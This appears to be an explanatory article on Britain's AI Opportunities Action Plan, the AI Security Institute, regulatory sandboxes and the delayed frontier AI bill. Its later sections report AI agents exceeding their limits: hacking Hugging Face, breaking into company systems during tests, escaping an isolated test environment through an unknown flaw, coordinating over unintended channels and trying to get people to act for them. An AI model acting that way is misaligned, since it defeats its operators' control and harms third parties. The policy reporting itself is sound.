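# Safety and frontier regulation in Britain's growth-first AI agenda

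## The plan, the institute and the terms of the debate

The AI Opportunities Action Plan is a set of 50 recommendations on artificial intelligence (AI) that Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, wrote for the British government. Keir Starmer's Labour government published it on 13 January 2025 and accepted nearly all of it the same day. The plan is mainly about how Britain could grow its economy by building more AI, using more of it and holding a stake in the companies that make it. A shorter part deals with safety and regulation. Civil-society groups, safety researchers and trade unions have objected that the pursuit of growth displaced protection, and ministers have replied that safety and wider use reinforce each other. Much of that dispute depends on who is responsible for what, and on a few terms that both sides use loosely.

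### The action plan

Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, commissioned the work on 26 July 2024, within weeks of Labour's election victory. He chose Clifford, who chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of research, to lead it. Kyle set out the brief in a UK government press release that day, *AI expert to lead Action Plan*. Clifford was to find out how AI could raise productivity, how Britain could grow AI companies able to compete abroad, and what computing power, talent and data this would take. The press release contains nothing on safety or regulation, and its brief shows that Kyle had ordered a plan for growth. Ministers may have been handling safety and regulation elsewhere, since a government institute for AI safety already existed.

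The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) has three parts. The first has 30 recommendations on foundations: data centres, data, skills and regulation. The second has 19 on using AI in public services and private firms. For public services, Clifford proposes a method called "scan, pilot, scale": look for uses of AI, try them quickly, then spread those that work. The third part has a single recommendation, for a new unit to back British companies at the leading edge. Clifford proposes this because he thinks Britain should be an "AI maker", with such companies of its own, and not merely an "AI taker", which uses what others build.

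The whole plan rests on a judgement about risk. Clifford argues that investing and preparing too little is much more dangerous than doing too much. If progress slows, Britain still gains from the AI that exists today; if it continues, a country without a stake will leave the important decisions to others. He calls this an asymmetric bet. His argument is about investment and does not settle how strict the rules for AI developers should be. The plan's best-known figure, that AI adoption could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030, needs some care because Clifford's source is a report by the firm Public First on Google's impact in the UK.

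The plan is officially an independent report. Kyle presented it to Parliament, but the recommendations are Clifford's, and none of them has legal force. Ministers set out their commitments in a second paper, the UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), where they answered each recommendation and in most cases gave a delivery date. Starmer wrote in the foreword that he was "happy to endorse" the plan. Ministers marked 47 recommendations "Agree" and two "Partially agree", and on copyright reform they said only that they had launched a consultation. The responses marked "Agree" range from commitments that specify a site and a number of megawatts to promises that the department "will explore" an idea.

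Clifford has since taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic, an American AI company. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister about the appointment. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), describes Clifford's plan to stay on as chair of ARIA as a clear conflict of interest. Her complaint is about ARIA, not the action plan, which he had finished well over a year earlier.

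### Frontier AI and three kinds of protection

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is software trained on very large amounts of data. A general-purpose model can produce computer code, answer questions about chemistry or draft a letter, while a narrow system does one job. Only a few companies make frontier models. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. The frontier moves quickly. According to the action plan, developers used 10,000 times as much computing power to train the frontier models of 2024 as they did for those of 2019.

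In arguments about these models and about AI in general, people use the word "safety" for at least three different kinds of protection.

One is the control of severe risks from frontier models. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave as examples misuse, such as help with cyber-attacks or chemical weapons, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Michelle Donelan, then the Secretary of State, conceded in the foreword that some of the risks were contentious. The worry became less abstract in July 2026, when several OpenAI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions, got past the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. In her September letter, Onwurah asked the government what this meant for Britain's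 safety framework.

A different kind is the protection of people affected by everyday AI systems. They include a job applicant wrongly rejected by screening software, or a woman whose photograph somebody turns into an intimate image. A system need not be near the frontier to do this damage, and a cheap old model may well be worse than a new one. The injured person mostly needs legal protections: a right against discrimination, a reason for the decision, and somebody with the power to put it right.

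Assurance means the checks, audits and tests that show whether an AI system works as claimed. Clifford mentions a marking tool that the Department for Education tested with teachers on the literacy work of year 4 pupils, aged eight or nine. It was 92% accurate when it used suitably coded educational data. An assurer would ask whether it is as accurate in other schools, with other pupils and without that data.

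The marking tool also shows why the three kinds of protection need separate treatment. It could pass every assurance test and still leave a child with a wrong mark and no way to challenge it. Tests of whether a frontier model can help to build a weapon do not help a head teacher judge whether the marks are right. Success with one kind of protection is therefore weak evidence about the others, although ministers and critics both sometimes argue as if it were strong.

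In practice the categories overlap. A school's marking tool may run on a frontier model, so a fault in the model can cause marking errors. The institute that tests frontier models also began with a remit that included bias, privacy and manipulation as well as weapons and loss of control.

### Existing regulators and a new institute

When Labour took office, Britain had no general law on AI. The previous Conservative government had set out its approach in a white paper in March 2023, and Donelan later described that approach as both pro-innovation and pro-safety in the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Existing regulators were to apply existing law, each in its own sector. If a bank uses AI to decide on loans, the Financial Conduct Authority oversees the financial services side and the Information Commissioner's Office the use of personal data. According to the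 Institute for Government's *Artificial intelligence*, these two regulators coordinate their work on AI with the competition authority and Ofcom, the communications regulator, through a joint forum. The forum also piloted a shared advice service for companies with new AI products.

Two features of this system favour growth. Many regulators have a legal duty to consider economic growth, known as the growth duty. Some also run sandboxes, supervised trials in which a firm may test a product under relaxed or adapted rules. Clifford points to the success of sandboxes with financial start-ups. He calls the British approach a source of strength and advises ministers to preserve it.

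Working through existing regulators suits everyday AI better than frontier AI. A lending tool can be overseen by whoever already regulates lending. A general-purpose model is used in every sector at once, and the company that trains it may not belong to any of them. The Conservatives seem to have noticed this problem. In *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025), the law firm Taylor Wessing recalls widespread rumours towards the end of their time in office that they meant to legislate, most likely on frontier models. MPs on the science committee were uneasy too. Computer Weekly quoted Greg Clark, the committee's chair in 2024, who supported working through existing regulators but worried that they had too little money compared with the big developers. He wanted the next government to be ready to legislate quickly.

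The Conservatives did create an institute for frontier AI, the AI Safety Institute (AISI). Rishi Sunak launched it in November 2023, around the time of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* explains that the institute made an earlier body, the Frontier AI Taskforce, permanent. It has been called the AI Security Institute, with the same initials, since February 2025.

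AISI mainly evaluates AI models. Its staff test what a model can do, for example whether it would make a cyber-attack easier for an unskilled person, and how well its safeguards withstand someone trying to break them. The case for having the state do this was that in 2023 most such tests took place inside the companies, where nobody outside could verify the results, and that some tests need secret knowledge about weapons that only governments hold.

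The founding paper also stated that AISI "is not a regulator", would not declare any system safe, and would take no responsibility for release decisions, which stayed with the companies. Access is voluntary, so AISI tests a company's model with the company's consent and on agreed terms. On its website, the AI Security Institute says it tests leading systems before their public release and works with the companies to make them safer.

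The same paper contains an early version of the argument that ministers now use against their critics. According to the paper, AISI would make advanced AI safer and so enable more people in Britain to adopt it. The claim that safety serves growth therefore predates both the action plan and the Labour government.

### From guidance to binding rules

Politicians who promise to "act" on AI may mean any of four instruments, which differ in what happens when a company refuses to cooperate.

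Guidance explains how a regulator reads the law or what it regards as good practice. In January 2025 the government told MPs that it would help regulators develop guidance on AI for their own sectors, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Ignoring guidance is not in itself illegal, but a firm that does so may break the law that the guidance explains.

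At the Bletchley summit, AI developers agreed to let AISI test their models before release. The following year, as Computer Weekly reported, the science committee raised concerns about press reports that AISI had failed to get access to some of those models. If the reports were right, AISI had no legal means of insisting on access, because the commitment was voluntary and developers could withdraw it.

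A statutory body exists under an Act of Parliament, which makes it harder for a later minister to abolish. The Act need not give it power to compel anyone. In the government response of January 2025, ministers said they intended to make AISI a statutory body. They told MPs the same month that the purpose was to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. Such an Act could have left every company as free as before to refuse to work with AISI.

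Binding rules are legal duties that a regulator or court can enforce. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament had not yet passed at the end of November 2026, would create such duties in a related field. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, it would require essential services such as hospitals and water companies to report serious cyber-attacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines for those that cut corners. The Bill imposes no general duty on developers to make frontier models safe.

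Giving AISI a statutory footing is different from imposing binding rules, though both need an Act of Parliament. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, wanted the statutory footing without the binding rules. Its *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends an independent technical body and warns against turning it into a regulator. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agreed in November 2026 that AISI should not be the regulator, but it called for a second body that could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training and block a release, as summarised in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. A minister could follow the think tank's recommendation on AISI in full and still give the committee almost nothing it asked for. The January 2025 papers also promised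 binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, in a bill that had not appeared by December 2026.

### Who has been responsible

Three prime ministers have had charge of this policy since 2023:

- Rishi Sunak (Conservative), until July 2024. His government formed the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in 2023 and founded AISI within its remit.
- Keir Starmer (Labour), from July 2024 to July 2026. DSIT kept both AI policy and AISI. Peter Kyle headed it when the plan came out, and Liz Kendall was its last Secretary of State. Kanishka Narayan became the junior minister for AI and online safety in September 2025.
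- Andy Burnham (Labour), since 20 July 2026. He abolished DSIT and promoted Narayan, who is now Minister for AI, attends Cabinet, and has posts in both the Cabinet Office and the business department.

The UK government split up DSIT, as set out in its *Machinery of Government changes* of 22 July. AI strategy, public-sector AI adoption and AISI went to the Cabinet Office. Science and innovation went to the business department, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Online safety, telecoms and the Government Digital Service, which builds the state's digital services, went to the culture department. Ministers did not say in the statement who would be responsible for assurance or for the regulation of AI as a whole. The first press reports described the change as a merger, which is misleading for AI. Times Higher Education's *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science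 department axed* (2026) and a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*, both had DSIT joining the Department for Business and Trade.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Cabinet Office, according to its official page in November 2026, although the footer of its separate website still named DSIT at the end of that month. More exactly, responsibility for AISI was to move to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* of 24 July. That office also contains Burnham's AI Taskforce, led by Narayan and chaired by Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser. The Taskforce's remit is to transform public services and unlock growth, so the body that tests frontier models now sits beside the unit meant to spread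 AI through the state.

Neither Burnham nor Vallance mentioned the dangers of frontier models in that July announcement, and Narayan offered only a phrase about securing the country. The emphasis had changed by 12 October, when Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, called public safety his non-negotiable priority and said that the government would legislate wherever necessary. On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, which questions prime ministers on behalf of the Commons, that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and offered the companies AISI's help with independent evaluation of their models, though they could decline it.

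## What the January 2025 plan said about safety and regulation

Clifford lists four principles that he tried to follow throughout the action plan, none of which is about protecting people. The government should be on the side of innovators, become a great customer for AI, draw in private capital and talent, and build on what Britain already does well. The principle about innovators matters most for regulation, because Clifford wants ministers to ask whether each element of the plan benefits people and organisations "trying to do new and ambitious things in the UK".

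Innovators sometimes want rules. Clifford says that clear rules give businesses the confidence to invest, and such rules pass his test. A rule that protects patients but slows down the companies selling to hospitals passes only if someone can show that innovators also benefit.

### The asymmetric bet

Clifford's asymmetric bet compares investing heavily in AI with holding back, both in a future where AI progress slows and in one where it continues. He argues that investing benefits Britain in both futures, and that the worst outcome is to hold back while progress continues. He admits that nobody can be certain what AI will look like in ten years, but judges that experts, on balance, expect rapid progress to continue. He does not discuss what happens if Britain holds back and progress slows, but presumably the country would save some money and miss some benefits.

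The risks in Clifford's argument are lost growth and lost influence. He gives little weight to wasted spending, although one of his footnotes suggests that it could be considerable. If hardware trends continue, he expects each pound spent on AI chips to buy eight times as much computing power by 2030, so a government that buys too much too early gets poor value. He also leaves out the possibility that progress continues and AI systems do serious damage, through misuse or loss of control. Yet he expects systems that plan and act towards a goal "very soon", and thinks that AI could be a dominant factor in national security by 2029.

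Clifford could reply that British investment makes little difference to that danger, because American companies will go on building frontier models whatever Britain spends. A British stake might even reduce the danger by giving the country the influence he wants it to have on the "values, safety and governance" of future AI. This is a reasonable answer for frontier models, if a stake does bring influence, but not for everyday systems. Britain decides how quickly its hospitals and councils adopt AI and under what rules, and faster adoption exposes more people to whatever errors the systems make. Clifford concludes that the government must be prepared to "absorb some risk", but some of that risk would fall on patients and pupils.

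The same reasoning can also support regulation. If AI turns out to be less powerful than expected, a few companies will have spent some time and money complying with a law on frontier models, but having no such law could do far more harm if AI turns out to be dangerous. Clifford warns against "underpreparing" as well as underinvesting, but he does not extend the argument to rules. To reject that step, he would need to show that an early law would drive investment away or lock in the wrong requirements. The plan contains no evidence on either point for frontier models.

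### Frontier models and recommendation 23

Nearly all of the plan's text on safety is in one part of its first chapter, which also covers copyright. Clifford writes there that the government must protect citizens from the most significant risks of AI and foster public trust, with particular attention to marginalised groups, without holding back what AI could achieve. He does not say which risks are the most significant. He does not mention cyber-attacks, chemical weapons or loss of control as dangers of AI, although AISI's founding paper had named all three.

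Recommendation 23 is the only one about regulating frontier models, and it has three parts. First, the government should keep funding AISI and let it grow, so that it can do more model testing and more research on safety and on how well society copes with AI. Second, ministers should quickly make clear how frontier models will be regulated. Third, any such regulation should make it a top priority to preserve the capability, trust and collaboration that AISI has built up.

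The condition about trust and collaboration limits what a law could require. AISI tests models because companies let it. A company that expected AISI's findings to lead to a fine or a blocked release would have a reason to show AISI less. A law that let AISI demand access, or made it report breaches to a regulator, might fail Clifford's condition even if it made the public safer. The condition also gives companies leverage over the law, because they can threaten to stop collaborating.

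Binding rules could still meet the condition. Parliament could give enforcement to a different body and keep AISI as a technical adviser, which is roughly what the Commons business committee proposed in November 2026. Clifford also wants to preserve AISI's capability, and binding rules might help, since an institute without access to the newest models soon loses the ability to judge them. But his wording favours rules that developers are willing to accept.

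The UK government agreed to recommendation 23 and gave Spring 2025 as the date. It said it would confirm AISI's funding through spending reviews and consult on legislation, and that it intended to make AISI a statutory body. Ministers did not comment on Clifford's condition about trust, which a statutory AISI without powers of compulsion would easily meet.

Ministers gave two purposes for the proposed law, listing growth first. It would "provide regulatory certainty to help kickstart growth" and protect citizens and assets from the critical risks of the next generation of the most powerful models. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding regulation to ensure the safe development and use of AI models, according to *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The two purposes can conflict. A weak law gives companies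 certainty, and so does a firm announcement that there will be no law, but neither does much to protect the public. The government's programme still had no AI bill in May 2026, although in October ministers tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let them inspect AI companies and test their systems, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.

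### What Clifford asked of regulators

Recommendations 25 to 28 concern existing regulators and recommendation 29 concerns assurance. Ministers marked all five "Agree".

| Clifford's recommendation | Government response, January 2025 | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| 25. Commit to funding regulators to build up their AI capabilities | Departments will ask their regulators what they need; DSIT and the Treasury will assess the answers | Spring 2025 |
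| 26. Include safe AI innovation in departments' strategic guidance to all regulators | Departments will stress it where they see an issue and the law requires or allows such guidance | From Spring 2025 |
| 27. Speed up AI in priority sectors, with initiatives such as sandboxes | The Regulatory Innovation Office, a government unit, will identify the sectors and work with regulators | From Spring 2025 |
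| 28. Require all regulators to report each year on how they have enabled innovation and growth through AI | Departments will request reports from regulators with significant AI activities | Update by Summer 2025 |
| 29. Invest in new assurance tools and build government-backed ones | DSIT will seek more money for AISI's grants and explore ways to grow the market | Spring 2026 |

In several of these responses, the government promised less than Clifford wanted. He asked ministers to commit to funding regulators, some of whose needs he called urgent, but they committed only to finding out what the needs were. A year later, the UK government's progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On*, listed an AI Capability Fund of £3.6 million and a Regulators' Pioneer Fund of £8.9 million. It also listed £240 million for AISI and up to £500 million for the unit that invests in British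 AI companies. Regulators have their own budgets too, so the two funds do not show their total spending on AI, but the funds are still small for the bodies that oversee most uses of AI in the country.

Clifford wanted the annual reports to show how long regulators took to publish guidance and decide on licences, and what resources they gave to AI. He did not ask for the number of complaints, errors or people harmed, so a regulator that prevented a lot of harm by deciding on licences slowly would look bad in such a report.

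The technology and business secretaries followed up in January 2026 by asking the Information Commissioner for a plan, due by the end of May, to enable safe AI-powered innovation, according to the Commissioner's office (ICO, 2026). Other regulators were to publish similar plans and then report every year.

### A central body that could override the rules

Clifford suspected that even with reporting, individual regulators might lack the incentive to promote innovation on the scale ministers wanted. If the evidence confirmed this, he wrote in recommendation 28, the government should consider more radical changes, such as a central body with a mandate to promote innovation across the economy and a higher tolerance for risk. This body could issue pilot sandbox licences for AI products that would override a sector's rules, and it would take on liability for all related risks. He suggested piloting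 the approach on a small scale, with specific uses of AI.

Ministers did not mention the central body in January 2025, but nine months later they proposed something close to it, the AI Growth Lab. The UK government announced the lab in *New blueprint for AI regulation could speed up planning approvals*, and the "blueprint" was mainly a way to relax existing rules.

DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a call for evidence, explains how the scheme might work. Parliament would first pass an Act giving ministers the power to set up sandboxes through secondary legislation. A sandbox would temporarily change or suspend particular rules that held back AI products. Each company taking part would need a licence with its own safeguards and monitoring, and the Lab could end a trial at any time. If a trial went well, ministers might make the change permanent for every company, again through secondary legislation.

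One of DSIT's examples is hospital scanning. Under the regulations on medical radiation, a trained professional must justify every X-ray or CT scan, and a registered professional must take legal responsibility for interpreting it. AI may flag a possible abnormality or draft a report, but it may not interpret the scan alone. DSIT thinks some models are likely to match or beat human accuracy. The Lab could relax the requirement in a supervised trial to test whether AI could work without a doctor checking every result.

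DSIT also proposed "red lines", meaning rules that no sandbox could change. Its intended list covered consumer protections, safety provisions, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property. The scanning example is hard to reconcile with that list, because DSIT itself describes the radiation regulations as laws to protect patients. Either they are not safety provisions or the red line has exceptions. The call for evidence lists consumer protections and safety provisions separately, but the list Narayan gave Parliament on 31 October 2025 had "consumer safety provisions" instead. He may only have been abbreviating, but his wording might not cover NHS hospital patients, who are not obviously consumers.

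The proposal also dropped Clifford's plan for his central body to take on liability for the risks of the products it licensed. DSIT said instead that consumers would keep their existing rights to redress, which leaves open who would pay if an AI system working alone missed a tumour. Luke Scanlon, a financial technology specialist at the law firm Pinsent Masons, asked for more clarity on liability, which he thought would make companies more likely to invest.

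DSIT did not link the Lab to the central body. It said the Lab would deliver the plan's commitment to sandboxes in recommendation 27, and it left open whether the government or the regulators would run the Lab. But a cross-economy scheme for suspending sector rules is much closer to Clifford's fallback in recommendation 28, which he had made conditional on evidence that regulators were not responding. Regular annual reporting had not begun by October 2025. DSIT did cite an earlier call for evidence in which 60% of responding businesses said regulation was a barrier to adopting AI, though businesses with a complaint were probably more likely to respond.

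When ministers sought stronger tools, they also had little evidence about whether regulators' existing incentive, the growth duty, had failed. The business department had not monitored how regulators applied the duty and so could not assess its effect, according to the National Audit Office's *DBT and HMT must improve support for regulators to kickstart economic growth*. Nearly three-quarters of the regulators the auditors surveyed said they were taking specific steps to apply it.

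In its economic case for the Lab, DSIT expected participating companies to attract 6.6 times as much investment as they would without it. It also pointed out that the Financial Conduct Authority's innovation programme, which includes a sandbox, had cut time to market by 40% compared with standard authorisations. Some of the difference may arise because programmes of this kind tend to select promising companies. Both figures measure only growth, and DSIT gave no comparable figure for harm to customers.

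The Lab needed an Act of Parliament before it could change any rules. In a Lords exchange of March 2026 recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, called the Lab "an excellent intervention" and asked ministers for a single AI bill covering every sector instead of separate measures in successive bills. In May ministers chose the separate measures. Lewis Silkin's *King's Speech 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing, found no dedicated AI bill in the government's programme, but it found sandbox powers in a proposed Regulating for Growth Bill. Those powers could lead to the permanent removal of some rules after successful trials, according to Pinsent Masons' *King's Speech*.

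In June the government launched a much weaker version of the Lab, starting with legal services. The Ministry of Justice's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* said that four regulators would help companies understand existing law, but legal requirements would stay the same and taking part would not count as approval. Ministers still wanted the stronger version. In July the UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026) told businesses that the Bill would let ministers "temporarily modify or disapply legislation" and make the change permanent if tests showed it was safe and effective. By then the idea had spread well beyond AI software. Peter Kyle, then business secretary, promoted it on a visit to a maker of uncrewed ships, according to the Department for Business & Trade's *UK to become world's fastest market to commercialise innovation with regulatory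 shake-up*.

Andy Burnham's government continued in the same direction. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (7 September 2026), the new Chancellor, John Healey, promised powers to help businesses test and scale technologies "from delivery robots to medical treatments".

Neither government had settled how much extra risk the public should bear. The auditors found in January 2026 that ministers wanted regulators to be less averse to risk but had not defined how much risk they would accept. Peers made the same complaint in May in the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *"Time to act" if regulation is going to help deliver growth*. They told ministers to decide how regulators should balance growth against protection, and to give political cover to any regulator they wanted to take more risk. Part of the Regulating for Growth Bill might address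 this. According to City AM's *Ministers to be handed 'statutory powers' to steer regulator's growth agenda*, the Bill would give leading regulators a legal mandate to prioritise growth without undermining their core function, and would let ministers define what growth means for each of them. But defining growth would not settle how many errors a regulator should tolerate in exchange for it.

### Assurance as a market

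In recommendation 29, Clifford sought to use assurance to increase trust in AI and therefore its adoption. He wanted the government to fund new assurance tools, partly through AISI's grants for research on safety across society, and to build some itself. Ministers spoke of growing a "domestic AI safety market".

By January 2026 the government had published a roadmap for third-party assurance, set up an £11 million innovation fund due to take its first applications that spring, and backed a new Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory. Officials were also considering whether the fund could pay for assurance trials alongside new AI products in the government's adoption hubs. There was less sign of the government-backed tools Clifford had asked for.

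He did not recommend making assurance compulsory. He wanted public contracts to set standards, so public bodies could require assurance from their suppliers, but a private employer could go on using untested recruitment software. A voluntary market helps most when customers want proof that a product works, and the people it is used on, such as job applicants, are often not the customers.

### How much of the plan concerns frontier risk

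Only one of the 50 recommendations, number 23, is for the government to address severe harm from the most capable models. Counting every recommendation that names AISI raises the total to three by adding number 29, which mentions the grants, and number 20, in which Clifford cites AISI's success in attracting talent as an example for government headhunters. A generous reader might count five by including number 5, on the security of AI infrastructure, and number 50, on gaining some influence over how frontier AI is governed.

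Counting recommendations is a rough measure because they vary so much in scope. Number 23 covers a national institute and a possible law, while number 46 covers a series of quick wins. The count shows how much of the plan is about subjects other than safety, but not how important Clifford thought safety was.

One could read the plan as treating safety as a foundation. Its safety recommendations are in the chapter "Lay the foundations to enable AI". Clifford also names AISI and Britain's flexible approach to regulation among the country's existing strengths. He calls these strengths "crucial prerequisites" and says the plan's ambition would not be credible without them.

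The other strengths on that list are research, start-ups and the presence of frontier companies in London, which suggests a different reading, that safety is one national asset among several. Much of recommendation 23 supports this. Clifford says that AISI's success is a growing source of international influence for Britain, and that continued investment will keep it attractive to leading safety researchers. In his foreword to the government response, Starmer similarly listed Britain's AI safety infrastructure between the size of its AI market and its pool of talent, and did not mention any risk from AI itself.

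The text better supports reading safety as an asset than as a foundation. If safety were a foundation, other parts of the plan would probably depend on it. Clifford does want the government to evaluate its pilots in public services, but he does not make any data centre, investment or contract conditional on AISI's findings. If AISI found that frontier models were becoming much more dangerous, nothing else in the plan would have to change. On regulation more generally, Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* described the plan as "not focused on the regulatory regime", though it noted some recommendations for improving it. Ministers may still have cared about frontier risk, since they had promised to deal with it in a separate law, but this left the plan heavily dependent on that law.

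### The same heading a year later

*One Year On* has a chapter on enabling safe and trusted AI through regulation, safety and assurance, with the same heading as Clifford's. It opens with the claim that safe and trusted AI is "a precondition for growth and public service transformation", which is stronger than any claim Clifford makes.

The chapter's strongest evidence is about AISI. Besides its £240 million, the institute had more than 100 researchers and had tested 30 frontier models. It had published a report on trends in frontier AI and a study of AI persuasion in the journal *Science*, and it chaired an international network on measuring and evaluating AI. Ministers had clearly kept the part of their promise about money and staff. These figures show how much work AISI did, but they are little evidence of whether any company made a model safer because of it.

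The chapter omits the rest of the answer to recommendation 23, with no mention of a consultation on frontier legislation, a law, or the intention to make AISI a statutory body. Ministers did claim to have "updated regulation", but the chapter's examples are sandboxes, money for regulators and requests for plans to enable innovation. These all help existing regulators or encourage them to support AI, and none creates a duty for frontier model developers.

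Liz Kendall, then Secretary of State, wrote in her foreword that Britain would succeed only if people were confident that AI was safe and were supported through the changes it brought. She then offered a unit to study the future of work and an AI training programme. These measures address the need for support but give workers no new protection against faulty AI systems.

Kendall counted 38 of the plan's 50 actions as met. The technology industry's trade body, techUK, largely welcomed this, but its *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026) listed "resolving regulatory uncertainty" among the work still in progress. A year earlier, ministers had given regulatory certainty as one of the main reasons for a law on frontier models.

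## The promised law on frontier AI and why it has not come

### A narrow promise

Labour promised a law on frontier AI before Clifford began work on the action plan. The party's manifesto for the July 2024 election, which Computer Weekly quoted at the time, offered "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Such a law would have placed no new duties on banks or hospitals that used AI, or on most of the companies that sell AI products.

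In February 2024, while Labour was still in opposition, Kyle said the party would introduce a statutory code requiring AI companies to share information about their testing, according to *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, a briefing by the law firm Bird & Bird.

The wording became more cautious after the election. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which sets out the laws a government plans to pass, the King said that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Euronews (2024) reported that its purpose was to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". The phrase "binding regulation" no longer appeared, and the King announced no bill. Bird & Bird's lawyers found nothing about the law's content in the speech or its briefing notes. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024), which researches the effects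 of data and AI on society, welcomed the commitment but told ministers to keep up momentum and produce a bill "as soon as is practicable".

Kyle gave Parliament more detail in a written statement on 26 July, the day he commissioned Clifford. He said the law would put AISI on a statutory footing with a permanent remit. It would apply to a small number of developers, avoid new rules for people who use AI, and focus on "the AI systems of tomorrow and not today". He promised a consultation "shortly". He also said the law would help growth by ending uncertainty for developers and making businesses and the public more confident. At this stage the law and the action plan were parts of one policy, and Kyle saw no conflict between them.

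In November 2024 Kyle said he would legislate within the next year (Jackson, 2025, *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*). In January 2025 ministers told MPs that they would publish the consultation "shortly" (A&O Shearman, *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence*), the same word Kyle had used six months earlier. The response to the action plan, published the same month, gave a date of Spring 2025.

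Ministers had still not said what the companies would have to do. Kyle's code would have made them disclose their own testing. Jackson describes the planned bill as a way to enforce the agreements that nine companies made in November 2023 to submit frontier models for government evaluation before release. A company could meet the first duty by sending the government a document, but the second would require it to give government scientists access to an unreleased model. A consultation would have forced ministers to choose between the two.

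### Delay in 2025 and 2026

The consultation did not open in spring 2025. In February, anonymous Labour sources had told the Guardian that ministers would not publish the bill before the summer, because they wanted to please Donald Trump's administration. Onwurah had believed the bill was coming soon. Jackson reports that by March she was no longer sure, and her committee had asked Patrick Vallance, then the science minister, whether the bill's absence was a response to American criticism of European regulation.

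Ministers then put off regulation in favour of a larger, "comprehensive" bill that might not appear until mid-2026, according to *Fake bridge, real consequences*, an article by the communications consultancy SEC Newgate. A wider bill takes longer to write and gives more people a reason to oppose it. It also lacks the advantage Kyle had claimed for the original proposals, which he had called "highly targeted". More than 100 MPs and peers joined calls for urgent regulation of frontier AI.

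Some of the impatience came from within Labour. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, published in December 2025 on the Labour news site LabourList, quotes "our Manifesto" and criticises the government for not having introduced a bill more than a year after promising one. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* argues against the delay by citing Kyle, who had said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs".

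The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill. On 20 May Narayan, then a junior minister, told MPs that the government was making AI development responsible through AISI, a larger assurance industry and "robust regulation at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief. Narayan was relying on rules for users and voluntary arrangements with developers, which nearly reversed the policy of July 2024, when Kyle wanted rules only for developers.

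In *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*, Hansen argues that ministers abandoned the manifesto pledge in favour of the Regulating for Growth Bill. He is right that the legislative programme included the growth bill but not the frontier law. However, he wrongly calls the pledge comprehensive, and a bill about sandboxes and regulators' duties could hardly replace a law on frontier developers.

The Guardian reported on 18 September 2026 that Starmer's ministers had explored making pre-launch tests compulsory, but that the work had lapsed. If the report is correct, officials had at least started on the more demanding of the two duties, so a lack of ideas does not explain why there is no bill.

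### The incidents of summer 2026

Burnham's government at first seemed keener on regulation. Narayan told the Financial Times that ministers rejected "tech boosterism" and would regulate against the "material risks" of AI, including those to jobs and national security, according to the law firm TLT (2026). He was more guarded soon afterwards, telling Reuters that ministers would consider compulsory testing before release if it came to seem the right mechanism. The priority, he said, was public safety and not "obsessing only with the mechanism", according to ITPro's *Reports* of early August.

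By then a series of incidents had made the question urgent. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July. Anthropic disclosed that versions of its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during security tests, as IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reported. On 28 July AISI also had an incident while testing an agent's cyber abilities. The institute said these incidents pointed to "a shift in the risk landscape", according to Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. A capable agent could now do harm by taking unauthorised actions while still inside a laboratory, in addition to the danger from people misusing a public model.

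On 4 September Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether he was considering new statutory requirements. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee also asked what duty anyone had to report such an incident.

On 7 September, *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to Parliament (Narayan, 2026, HCWS314), gave the government's account of incidents involving AI agents. In each case, Narayan wrote, people had given an agent a task and left it to work for hours or days, and the agent had decided for itself how to proceed. One agent used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents set up unintended channels and coordinated through them for several days. Some agents tried to get real people to act for them, for instance by putting malicious code on the internet.

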